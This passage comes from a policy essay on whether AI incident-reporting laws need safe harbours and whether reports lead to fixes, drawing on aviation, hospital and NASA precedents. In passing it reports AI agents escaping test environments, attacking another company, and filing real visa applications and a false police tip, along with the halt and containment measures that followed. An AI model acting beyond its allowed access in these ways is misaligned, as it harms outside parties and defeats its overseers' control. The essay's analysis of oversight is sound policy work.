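Counts can also rise because officials start counting properly. According to Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, the FAA's separate database of near collisions had missed so many reports that the agency raised its total for 1984 from 299 to 589. Pilots and crews reported 758 in 1985, after the FAA changed its procedures. That is a 29% increase over the corrected 1984 figure, but compared with the original figure, reports would appear to have more than doubled.

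The best counts before and after a change in the law come from Denmark, where a 2001 law gave immunity to aviation staff who reported an incident within 72 hours, except for accidents, sabotage and negligence due to substance abuse. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), published by the Global Aviation Information Network, a safety group of airlines and governments, gives the results. Denmark's air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, which is a fairer comparison because controllers already reported those incidents before the law.

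Besides granting immunity, Denmark's law made it an offence to fail to report an incident or to breach a reporter's confidentiality, so the increase in reports can't show how much each part contributed. But it does show that a duty to report and strong protection can work together. That matters for AI because the state laws impose only the duty.

### Why hospital staff don't report

American medicine tried to separate legally protected reports from public accountability. *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 Institute of Medicine report, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 US hospital patients a year, and it proposed two reporting systems. In the first, hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries to the states, and the public could learn about them. In the second, staff would report minor harm and near misses voluntarily, and Congress would keep those reports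 out of court.

Congress set up a voluntary reporting system for medical errors in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a "patient safety organisation", and courts generally can't admit that analysis as evidence or make the hospital disclose it. A patient who sues can still use medical records and other documents kept for separate reasons. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court decided that the protection didn't cover incident reports that state law required hospitals to produce.

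Participation has been moderate. In 2019, fourteen years after the law passed, the federal health department's inspector general found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals were working with a patient safety organisation.

The inspector general has also measured how much harm hospitals fail to record. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), reviewers identified harmful events from Medicare patients' records and asked the hospitals whether staff had reported them internally. Staff had reported only 14%. According to hospital administrators, staff hadn't recognised another 61% as reportable, and the remaining 25% were events of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't in these cases. A 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found a much smaller gap, though the two studies may not have counted in the same way.

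On those 2012 figures, about seven in ten of the missing reports were never filed because nobody thought the event was reportable. Fear could still have played a part, since administrators classified the reasons and might prefer to attribute a nurse's silence to confusion rather than fear. But surveys of staff also point to several causes.

In *Reasons for Not Reporting Adverse Incidents* (1999), Charles Vincent and colleagues asked staff in two British maternity units why incidents went unreported. The main reasons were fear that junior colleagues would be blamed, a heavy workload, and a belief that the case didn't merit a report. Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia for *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (2006). The most common barrier, mentioned by 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses, was that staff never heard what happened to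 their reports.

Legal protection would do little to encourage reports from people who are too busy, don't recognise the incident or expect no reply. NASA seems to have understood this early. Reynard expected most people to stop reporting if they saw no results, and NASA returns the strip with a letter of thanks, two blank forms and its latest safety bulletin.

### Companies are not pilots

Evidence from aviation is hard to apply to AI developers because their circumstances differ from a pilot's. A pilot may be the only person who knows about a mistake, so nobody else learns of it unless the pilot reports it. When a model escapes a test environment, it usually leaves logs, and many employees may know about it. The developer also has lawyers who can review every sentence of a report, and far more money than a pilot for a plaintiff to pursue.

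Anonymity also works less well for AI developers than for flight crews. A crew that reports to ASRS is one of thousands, but there are only a handful of large frontier developers. If a report describes 700 agents attacking a company that hosts AI models, readers can tell that the developer is OpenAI even if its name is deleted. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of a paper led by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, suggests removing names from reports that could damage a developer's reputation. That might work for problems that every laboratory has.

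Liability can also distort reporting inside a company. Some airlines have pilots report to the employer through in-house programmes, and NASA warns that staff may hold back and the company may suppress whatever puts it in a bad light. The lessons also stay in the company unless it shares them, which United did not do in 1974. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with each other, though it is unclear how they have used the agreement.

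Some direct evidence about companies comes from *Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel. They studied which firms used a US Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for those that find, report and correct their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if the agency had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. State laws that granted immunity also seemed to encourage reports. But Short and Toffel found no evidence that giving companies a legal privilege over their environmental audits helped.

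This suggests that companies report partly because they expect to be caught, as in the invented example above. It also gives some reason to doubt whether keeping AI incident reports out of court would be enough to get developers to report. But environmental violations are often routine breaches with predictable fines, while a developer whose model has hacked another company faces consequences that are much harder to predict.

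### What protection the AI laws give

The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but that exemption doesn't normally stop a court from ordering a company to produce a report in a lawsuit. The laws' reporting sections give no privilege or immunity. The table compares these laws with three other American schemes, including the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, whose reporters, like AI developers, are mostly organisations.

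| Scheme | Secret from the public | Kept out of civil trials | Protection from penalties | Identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Names only | No general privilege, but NASA keeps no names | Waiver, on conditions | Yes |
| Patient safety law, 2005 | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | None for the error itself | Not required |
| Cyber-incident law, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Officials can't base enforcement on the report alone | Before sharing with industry |
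| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | Yes | No express protection | None | In yearly summaries |

The cyber-incident law is probably the best model for AI. It requires companies to report, but bars litigants from obtaining the report, or any document created solely to prepare it, and from using either in a trial. Litigants can still obtain and use other evidence of the same incident. Congress was thus willing to give large organisations use immunity for reports it required them to make, and the AI laws could borrow the wording.

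The recipients of the reports also differ from aviation's. In Illinois, reports go to the official who can sue for penalties, and in New York they may reach such an official. Wei and Heim found in nine safety-critical industries that reporting systems rarely combine learning from incidents with punishing those responsible, because the two aims call for opposite designs. They suggest that governments may need separate systems. California's Office of Emergency Services is a more neutral recipient, but it can pass the reports to other agencies.

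The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 offer another route. Hoefer notes that they include channels for sharing incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. NIST is the nearest equivalent to NASA because it sets standards and doesn't punish companies. But it is part of the Commerce Department, where all three major bills before Congress would put a new AI regulator. If one of them passes, developers may wonder how separate NIST is from the regulator.

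SAFE, a proposed private reporting framework, has the same gap as the state laws. More than 120 organisations have backed it, according to TinyFish (2026), a company that sells AI agents. It would require companies to preserve nine kinds of evidence after an incident, but as of August it had no safe harbour and no independent recipient for reports.

### The suits against OpenAI

Recent lawsuits against OpenAI show why a developer's lawyers might advise caution. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide blame ChatGPT for encouraging him. They allege that the company's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, and argue that OpenAI therefore knew he was in danger. OpenAI denies responsibility. Families and users filed seven more suits that November over suicides and delusions.

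These cases show how a record that a company creates for safety can later help prove that it knew about a danger. A developer could respond by acting faster on warnings or by keeping fewer records of them. The state laws do little to prevent the latter, since they don't specify what evidence a company must keep. However, these cases are not about critical safety incidents, and a safe harbour for incident reports would not have affected them.

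California's November 2026 suit, which grew out of the Hugging Face breach, is more relevant. Another developer could easily conclude that OpenAI admitted an incident it had no clear duty to report and ended up in court.

Fear of liability alone doesn't seem to explain whether OpenAI discloses incidents. Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was looking for the culprit, so silence might only have delayed the suit and made it worse. OpenAI also continued to publish incidents in October, after the state had subpoenaed it. Fear may have affected what OpenAI disclosed more than how often. OpenAI left out its exact instructions to the agents, and the outside investigation didn't cover May. Both limits could reflect legal caution, but they could also reflect concerns about security or trade secrets.

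### Safe harbours and the people harmed

GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. But a safe harbour could deprive victims of compensation. If an AI agent empties a small company's bank account, for example, its developer shouldn't be able to avoid the company's claim by filing a report.

The precedents mostly avoid this by protecting reports of near misses but not of serious harm. ASRS excludes accidents, as did Denmark's immunity, and the Institute of Medicine wanted public accountability for deaths and serious injuries. In Bloomberg Government's article, Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed a similar division for AI, with mandatory reporting of the most serious events and voluntary reporting of near misses.

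The state AI laws mostly cover events that have already done serious harm, for which aviation offers the reporter no protection. They mostly leave out near misses, where the argument for protection is strongest. Adding a broad safe harbour to the present laws would therefore protect the wrong reports. If legislators extend the laws to near misses, as GovAI also recommends, they should add the protection at the same time.

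Use immunity would disadvantage victims less than a waiver of liability would. Victims couldn't quote the company's report, but they could still obtain logs, question engineers and hire their own experts. They would lose the company's explanation of what went wrong, which may be the hardest part to reconstruct from 70,000 messages between agents. IAPS describes a similarly narrow safe harbour, which covers liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". IAPS would pair it with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

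A developer should also lose its protection if it doesn't promptly tell whoever its model has harmed. Otherwise a company could report an intrusion to the state in confidence and leave the victim unaware. The public should learn from these reports too. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, a pilot who once filed an ASRS report after clipping restricted airspace argues that confidential reporting for AI will succeed only if it produces public lessons.

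### Can reporting reduce the risk of a lawsuit?

Jeanmarie disagrees with Thierer about litigation. She argues that a company that gets sued has to show it acted reasonably, and that a record of reporting incidents, learning from them and making improvements is evidence that it did.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that disclosing errors need not lead to more legal claims. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors, apologising, and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), by Allen Kachalia and colleagues, compared the periods before and after the full programme. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.75. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims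 were falling elsewhere in Michigan at the time.

AI developers may not get the same result. The Michigan hospitals spoke to the people they had hurt and paid them, while an AI company's confidential report to a state agency gives a victim nothing. Jeanmarie's argument also applies only to companies that fixed the problem. If a developer reported the same failure three times and kept running the same tests, its reports would be excellent evidence of negligence. That may be a good reason for the public to want the reports, but it also gives the developer a reason to write as little as possible.

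### What would settle the question

To test whether a state's safe harbour increases reporting, researchers could take incidents found by someone other than the developer and compare the share the developer had reported before and after the law changed. This would be better than just counting reports, since the aviation figures show how easily a count can change for other reasons. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, and repeating that work before and after the change would provide the incidents needed. If the share reported rose while detection and definitions stayed the same, the safe harbour probably helped. Researchers could also compare what the reports contain, such as whether they include a root cause or when staff first noticed a problem.

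Comparing states would work less well, because the same few companies report to all of them. If New York protected reports and Illinois did not, a developer would still have to report to Illinois, whose Attorney General could use the information. A federal pilot could avoid this by protecting near-miss reports nationally for two years while independent investigators check a random sample against the companies' logs.

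The lawsuits may supply some of the evidence. Internal emails that emerge in California's case could show whether OpenAI's lawyers delayed or shortened its disclosures, unless attorney-client privilege keeps them secret. Outsiders can also watch whether OpenAI keeps publishing cases. It published 19 between July and mid-October, before the state sued. If the disclosures stop while its models keep misbehaving at a similar rate, Thierer's worry about litigation will look much stronger.

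## Do reports lead to fixes?

A safe harbour might bring in more candid reports, but reports only protect people if someone acts on them. Someone has to analyse each report, find the cause and devise a fix. The system's operator then has to adopt the fix, and someone should check later that it worked. Wei and Heim call reporting only the first step towards learning, and think the later steps are still immature in AI.

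In aviation, reports sometimes lead to fixes. Late on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting to take off, and pulled up about 60 feet above the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents but has no regulatory power, explained the mistake in *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018). The airport had closed one of two parallel runways and switched off its lights. The crew expected to see two runways, so they mistook the open runway for the closed one and the taxiway for the open runway.

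Within about a month, the FAA stopped letting pilots land there by sight alone at night while a parallel runway was closed. It later introduced software that warns controllers when an aircraft lines up with a taxiway, which also lets the agency check how often this still happens. Some evidence was still lost, because the plane flew again before Air Canada's senior staff understood how serious the incident was, and the cockpit recorder taped over the pilots' conversation.

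### What a count of reports measures

The number of reports is a poor guide to whether such a chain is working. The number depends on how many dangerous events happen, how often somebody notices one, and how often that person reports it. Suppose a hospital's staff report 10% of 1,000 errors. If the hospital then halves its errors and persuades staff to report 30% of them, reports rise from 100 to 150. Someone who saw only the totals would think the hospital had become more dangerous.

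Better detection, like greater candour, can raise a company's incident count even if its models behave no worse than before. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents, so a company that improved its monitors could find more.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. A year later the NTSB's chairwoman gave Congress the investigators' full analysis. Her testimony, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), contains counts of close encounters near the airport that differ widely depending on which people or systems did the counting.

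| Source | What it counted | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Army pilots' hazard reports | Near collisions in the area | 0 |
| Other pilots' voluntary reports, 2020–2024 | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | About 1.5 |
| Radar data, 2018–2025 | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an airplane | 5.6 |
| Collision-avoidance systems, 2023–2025 | Alarms telling pilots to climb or descend | About 15 |
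| Automated position data, 2021–2024 | Helicopter and airplane within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height | 390 |

The Army's count of zero reflected how little its pilots used the reporting system. Pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the collision.

The largest count is 15,214 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in 85 of these encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. According to FlightGlobal, Homendy told reporters that the FAA could have used the data at any time.

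Between June 2022 and May 2025, a few months after the collision, an automated system flagged 874 events around the airport for FAA review. FAA staff classed none as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they didn't normally look for voluntary reports from pilots and controllers about the same events.

But some of the airport's controllers had already found the cause and a remedy. One helicopter route ran so close to a runway's approach path that a helicopter at the maximum altitude of 200 feet could pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a working group at the control tower proposed moving or closing that stretch of the route. FAA managers didn't adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision hotspots on pilots'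 charts, but the agency refused because it used the term "hotspot" for hazards on the ground.

The process therefore failed twice, when reviewers missed the pattern and when managers rejected the remedy. The second failure is more troubling for supporters of mandates, because more reports would not have given the controllers the power to move the route. The FAA removed that stretch from its charts on 14 March 2025, three days after an urgent NTSB recommendation. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's "failure to act on recommendations" among the causes of the collision.

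Others who could have reduced the danger never heard about it. A helicopter without collision-avoidance equipment can set off an alarm in an airliner without the helicopter's pilot knowing. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off these alarms. The NTSB now wants the FAA to promptly notify everyone involved in such an event and to publish a database of close encounters.

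Getting recommendations adopted has remained difficult since the investigation. The NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). One recommendation would require cockpit equipment that could have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. Eighteen months after the crash, the House and Senate still had competing safety bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

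### The months between two 737 MAX crashes

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia 19 weeks later, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

The first opportunity to prevent this came the night before the first crash, when another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft and landed safely. Indonesia's accident investigators found in their 2019 final report that the crew's log didn't mention the continuous stall warning or the emergency procedure the pilots had needed to regain control, and that neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about them.

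Nine days after the crash, the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive telling pilots which procedure to use. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* recounts that the agency had deleted the mention of MCAS from the draft because it thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines three days after the directive, when many of them had already asked for information.

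After the first crash, the FAA's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail for the first time, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The agency estimated that the system could cause 15 fatal accidents over the aircraft's service life if it wasn't changed, FlightGlobal reported. The FAA still let airlines fly the MAX while Boeing redesigned the software. The target date for the redesign was 12 April 2019, and the second plane crashed 33 days before it.

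In the meantime, safety depended on the pilots. The FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within 10 seconds, according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", but according to the House committee, Boeing never told the FAA. If only 70 crews in 100 could react in time, instead of 99, a malfunction would be 30 times as likely to end in a crash as the FAA believed.

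In this case, officials had identified the danger and a permanent fix was on its way. The response failed because the temporary fix relied on an assumption that nobody had properly checked. According to HSToday, a later inspector general's review found that the FAA had followed its usual risk-assessment process, but that the process had weaknesses. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it responded to an escape by telling staff to watch its agents more closely, without testing whether they could spot the next escape in time.

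### Two million reports a year in England

England's health service tried to copy aviation on a much larger scale. A government expert group complained in *An Organisation with a Memory* (2000) that hospitals kept repeating the same mistakes. At least 13 patients had died or become paralysed since 1985 because staff had wrongly injected a drug into the spine. The group recommended a national reporting system, and the National Reporting and Learning System opened in 2003.

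The National Reporting and Learning System was receiving more than a million reports a year by about 2010 and around two million by the end of the decade. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) examined almost six million of them. About 70% described events that did no harm, and 0.9% described severe harm or death. The paper concluded that the reports were not a sound basis for comparing hospitals.

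Reading two million reports at ten minutes each would take about 333,000 hours, or the full-time work of roughly 200 people. A small national team instead concentrated on deaths and severe harm, and it found some hazards this way. In 2008, for example, the agency in charge warned hospitals about overdoses of the sedative midazolam and told them to restrict the high-strength version.

In *The Frustrating Case of Incident-Reporting Systems* (2008), Kaveh Shojania, a physician who studies patient safety, argued that voluntary reports capture too small and uneven a share of medical errors to measure safety, and that hospitals had put more effort into collecting reports than into using them. Carl Macrae, who had studied how airlines investigate close calls, argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that hospitals had copied the wrong part of aviation's approach. They encouraged staff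 to report everything and treated a rising number of reports as progress, while airline investigators used reports mainly to find surprising events that deserved a closer look.

The health service began replacing the system in 2021 and closed it in 2024. The technology was old, and hospitals had to enter serious incidents in a second database. The new service, Learn from Patient Safety Events, combines the two databases and uses machine learning to help analyse the text of reports. The health service also changed its rules on investigations so that hospitals could examine fewer incidents in more depth.

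It is still unclear whether all this reporting made patients safer. Charitini Stavropoulou, Carole Doherty and Paul Tosey reviewed 43 studies from various countries in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (2015). They found some evidence that reports had changed how hospitals worked, but little evidence that patients were harmed less. Many studies compare one hospital before and after a change, so they can't separate the effect of reporting from the effects of other changes. Some use the number of reports as their measure of harm. England introduced its system nationwide within a few years, so researchers had no similar hospitals without it to compare.

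There is better evidence that mandatory reporting can prevent harm by making companies more careful, even if nobody learns from the reports. A study of American data-breach laws, cited by Wei and Heim, found that requiring companies to notify state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by about 10% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also stolen the key. In states that ended the exemption for such cases, complaints fell by about 13%. For AI reporting to deter harm in the same way, the law would have to define reportable incidents to include the ones companies are actually having, which the state AI laws mostly fail to do.

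### Who reads reports about AI

Officials who receive AI incident reports are unlikely to have England's problem of too many reports to read. Even under a much broader definition, the earlier estimate was 760 reports a year, which four or five people could read. It is less certain that those people could get anything changed.

California's reports go to Cal OES, which mainly responds to emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. It is unclear how many of its staff could judge a technical explanation of why a model escaped. The reporting sections of the three state laws don't require officials to find the cause of an incident or recommend a fix. By comparison, federal law gives the Department of Transportation 90 days to reply to an NTSB recommendation, and the board publishes its assessment of the reply.

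The state laws also do little to help developers learn from one another, because they will mostly have to rely on the annual summaries. If one developer discovered a flaw in widely used testing software in January, its competitors might not hear about it from the state until the following year.

The European Commission's AI Office is better equipped, with specialist staff and stronger powers. The American government has expertise at NIST, but no settled system. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI, reports the findings of a May meeting with more than 400 participants. As of November, the agency still listed sharing information and assigning responsibilities as future work.

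Even a good recipient needs companies to cooperate. American railways have a confidential reporting system that NASA also runs, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. A mandate solves the participation problem, but it can't make companies supply useful detail. The public AI Incident Database relies on news reports instead. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents then in the database and found that the news reports rarely had enough technical detail for another developer to avoid the same failure. Since the database's editors began recording official responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents had received one.

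### What the AI companies changed in 2026

The incidents of 2026 led to changes at the companies responsible. On 18 August, four weeks after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It also halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access.

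OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It had found that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including the visa applications and the false police tip.

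These are substantial remedies, and the companies adopted them within weeks or months of finding the problems. But the remedies followed internal reviews and voluntary disclosures, so they don't show that a legal duty to report leads to fixes.

Companies also seem to have been slow to learn from each other's incidents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that agents under test had attacked an outside company. In August, an Anthropic model under test submitted 19 real visa applications. The technical failures differed, but both companies had let an evaluation reach the outside world, and Anthropic cut off internet access only after finding incidents of its own. If a government agency had asked every laboratory in July to check its test environments, it might have prevented the August applications, but no American agency had a clear duty to send such an alert.

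OpenAI's halt system also addresses only part of what went wrong in July. The ability to stop a job in 35 seconds would have helped little during the eleven days between the start of the main attack and OpenAI's internal alert. Better monitoring might shorten that delay, but no published test shows outsiders whether it has.

### Company investigators and independent ones

A developer should usually investigate first, because it has the logs, knows the software and can shut down a dangerous job the same day. But it also has reasons to settle on a cause that is cheap to fix or makes the company look good. The FAA had a similar conflict of interest near Washington, where it designed the helicopter routes, directed the traffic and reviewed its own safety data. After the collision, it analysed helicopter routes around the country for similar hazards but left out Reagan airport.

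METR and Redwood Research published their study of the Hugging Face breach five weeks after OpenAI accepted responsibility. The NTSB took about a year to investigate the Washington collision, but it didn't have to accept limits like those OpenAI set for METR and Redwood. It held a three-day hearing, questioned managers, examined years of data and made 50 new recommendations.

Richards and colleagues describe Macrae's 2022 analysis of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. He could do this because regulators had investigated the crash and published detailed reports. Most AI incidents have no such reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

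Even an independent board like the NTSB can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, and it has complained that the FAA repeatedly failed to hand over promised information. An AI board would also have to recruit people whom the laboratories pay very well. It would need a legal right to see the logs, and developers should have to respond publicly to its recommendations.

### What would settle the question

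The easiest evidence to collect is what happens to each report. Cal OES could publish how many reports led to a follow-up question, a diagnosed cause, a recommended change and a verified change. If its first annual summary gives only the number of reports, the public will learn very little about whether the system works.

AI developers can test a fix by rerunning the incident, which airlines can't do. Suppose a company repeats the conditions of an escape 300 times with its new safeguards and the model never gets out. The true escape rate is then below 1%, with 95% confidence. A rate just under 1% would still be too high for a company that runs thousands of such jobs a day, so it would need many more trials. The result could also mislead if the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual. Unannounced drills with an outside observer would also help, particularly if they measured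 how long staff took both to notice an escape and to stop it.

It is harder to show that the mandate caused the fixes. Investigators could record when an authority warned developers about a hazard, when each developer fixed it, and whether similar incidents then became rarer while monitoring stayed the same. The reports would clearly have done some good if laboratories fixed the hazard within weeks of the warning, before having an incident of their own. But if each laboratory waited for its own incident, as Anthropic appears to have done in 2026, the reports would have informed officials without making the next laboratory any safer.

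## Does frequent reporting make failure seem normal?

A report that leads to no fix can do harm if its readers conclude that the failure is acceptable. Sociologists use the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people come to accept repeated departures from a safety standard. The term comes from a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of a booster rocket. NASA had known for years that gas was damaging these seals.

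### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research on the Challenger disaster expecting to find that managers had broken the rules. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found from the records that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding whether to fly and consistently followed it.

Engineers couldn't observe the O-rings during flight, so they inspected them afterwards, worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it, for instance with heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning, and they judged the remaining damage an acceptable risk. That judgment became the precedent for the next flight. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* describes how a second O-ring held each time the first one leaked, and how NASA waived its requirements for the seals instead of stopping to redesign the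 joint.

Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the pattern of damage was also misleading. A bad flight was often followed by one with little or no damage, so a fix seemed to have worked. Some damage occurred in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected it to happen again. Other damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

Before each launch, NASA's four-level Flight Readiness Review examined the engineers' risk assessments in formal, adversarial meetings. But the reviewers depended on the engineers' own analysis, and NASA's safety staff couldn't run independent tests. Vaughan writes that the review "ratified" the decision to keep flying. Everyone at the agency knew about the damage, and the reporting system worked as intended. But it contributed to the problem, because each approved report gave the next reviewer another reason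 to approve.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. They didn't have enough data to persuade NASA, the company's managers overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F.

By then, shuttles had flown 24 missions without a disaster, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Even if each flight had a one-in-25 chance of disaster, there would be about a 38% chance of getting through 24 flights without one.

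The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more blame on missing reporting requirements, poor analysis of trends and managers who didn't pass on bad news. NASA responded by recording every anomaly and tracking the trends. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, because foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the wing, which was also a familiar problem. Budget cuts had weakened the new safety work by then, so Columbia isn't a clean test of whether better records prevent accidents, but it suggests that recording every anomaly isn't enough.

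### Why a near miss can be reassuring

Experiments have found a similar tendency in individuals. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a manager whose space project had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one who failed.

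Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided how much risk to take with its wheels. Those given an extra paragraph about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

A near miss can be a good reason to worry less. Someone who doesn't know how often an escape ends in disaster learns something from fifty escapes that didn't. But people who take the risk even though they still think failure is just as likely as before aren't learning from the evidence in that way.

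The two researchers and a colleague, Matthew Cronin, later asked about 100 MBA students and other people interested in risk whether they would buy flood insurance for a house in a hurricane zone. One group heard nothing about past near misses, another heard of one the year before, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons, according to ASIS's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011). Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that, across the study's experiments, near misses made both risk professionals and members of the public less likely to protect themselves.

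Other researchers have found much the same. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes an experiment in which 142 pilots read about fictional flights into doubtful weather and treated the close calls much like the safe landings. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, in which people focus on the case in front of them and forget how often such situations end badly.

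Most of this evidence comes from invented scenarios, but evidence from real evacuations is more encouraging. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of South Carolinians who evacuated in 1996 before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. That experience played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. A false alarm isn't quite the same as a lucky escape, but people with their own homes at stake may be less likely to become complacent than volunteers in an experiment.

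### Writing a report that worries the right people

The wording of a report can counter the effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

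An AI developer could truthfully describe one (invented) event in either way:

| Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|
| An agent left its test environment and reached a hospital's records. It changed nothing, and staff shut it down. | An agent left its test environment and reached a hospital's records. It changed nothing only because the password it had found gave read-only access. None of our safeguards would have stopped it. |

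The state forms described earlier call for a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and the reassuring version would be enough. A better form would have the filer explain what kept the event from doing more harm, and whether that was a safeguard or luck.

But Dillon compares people who hear the alarming version with people who hear the reassuring one. An alarming report might therefore only remove the false comfort a reassuring one gives, leaving readers no more careful than if they had heard nothing. If every report described a narrow escape from catastrophe, readers would learn to discount them, so the form should let a company write that a tested safeguard worked, when it did.

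### Inside the company

AI developers work in conditions like those Vaughan described. Their newest models are experimental, odd behaviour is common, and competition rewards developers for continuing. By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. With so many episodes, staff will come to see some kinds of failure as routine.

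OpenAI's excuse for keeping quiet about the German wiki was that the episode resembled ones it had already shared. That sounds like normalisation, though the company may simply have thought there was no new lesson to publish. Even so, repetition is a poor excuse for silence, because a failure that keeps happening has not been fixed.

OpenAI has paused training more than once, and Anthropic cut its evaluations off from the internet. These disruptive steps are evidence against complacency, but they aren't conclusive. NASA also grounded the shuttle for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but kept flying it with ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. To judge whether the laboratories are complacent, outsiders would need to know how they treat minor failures, and the published cases include little about that.

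### Among regulators

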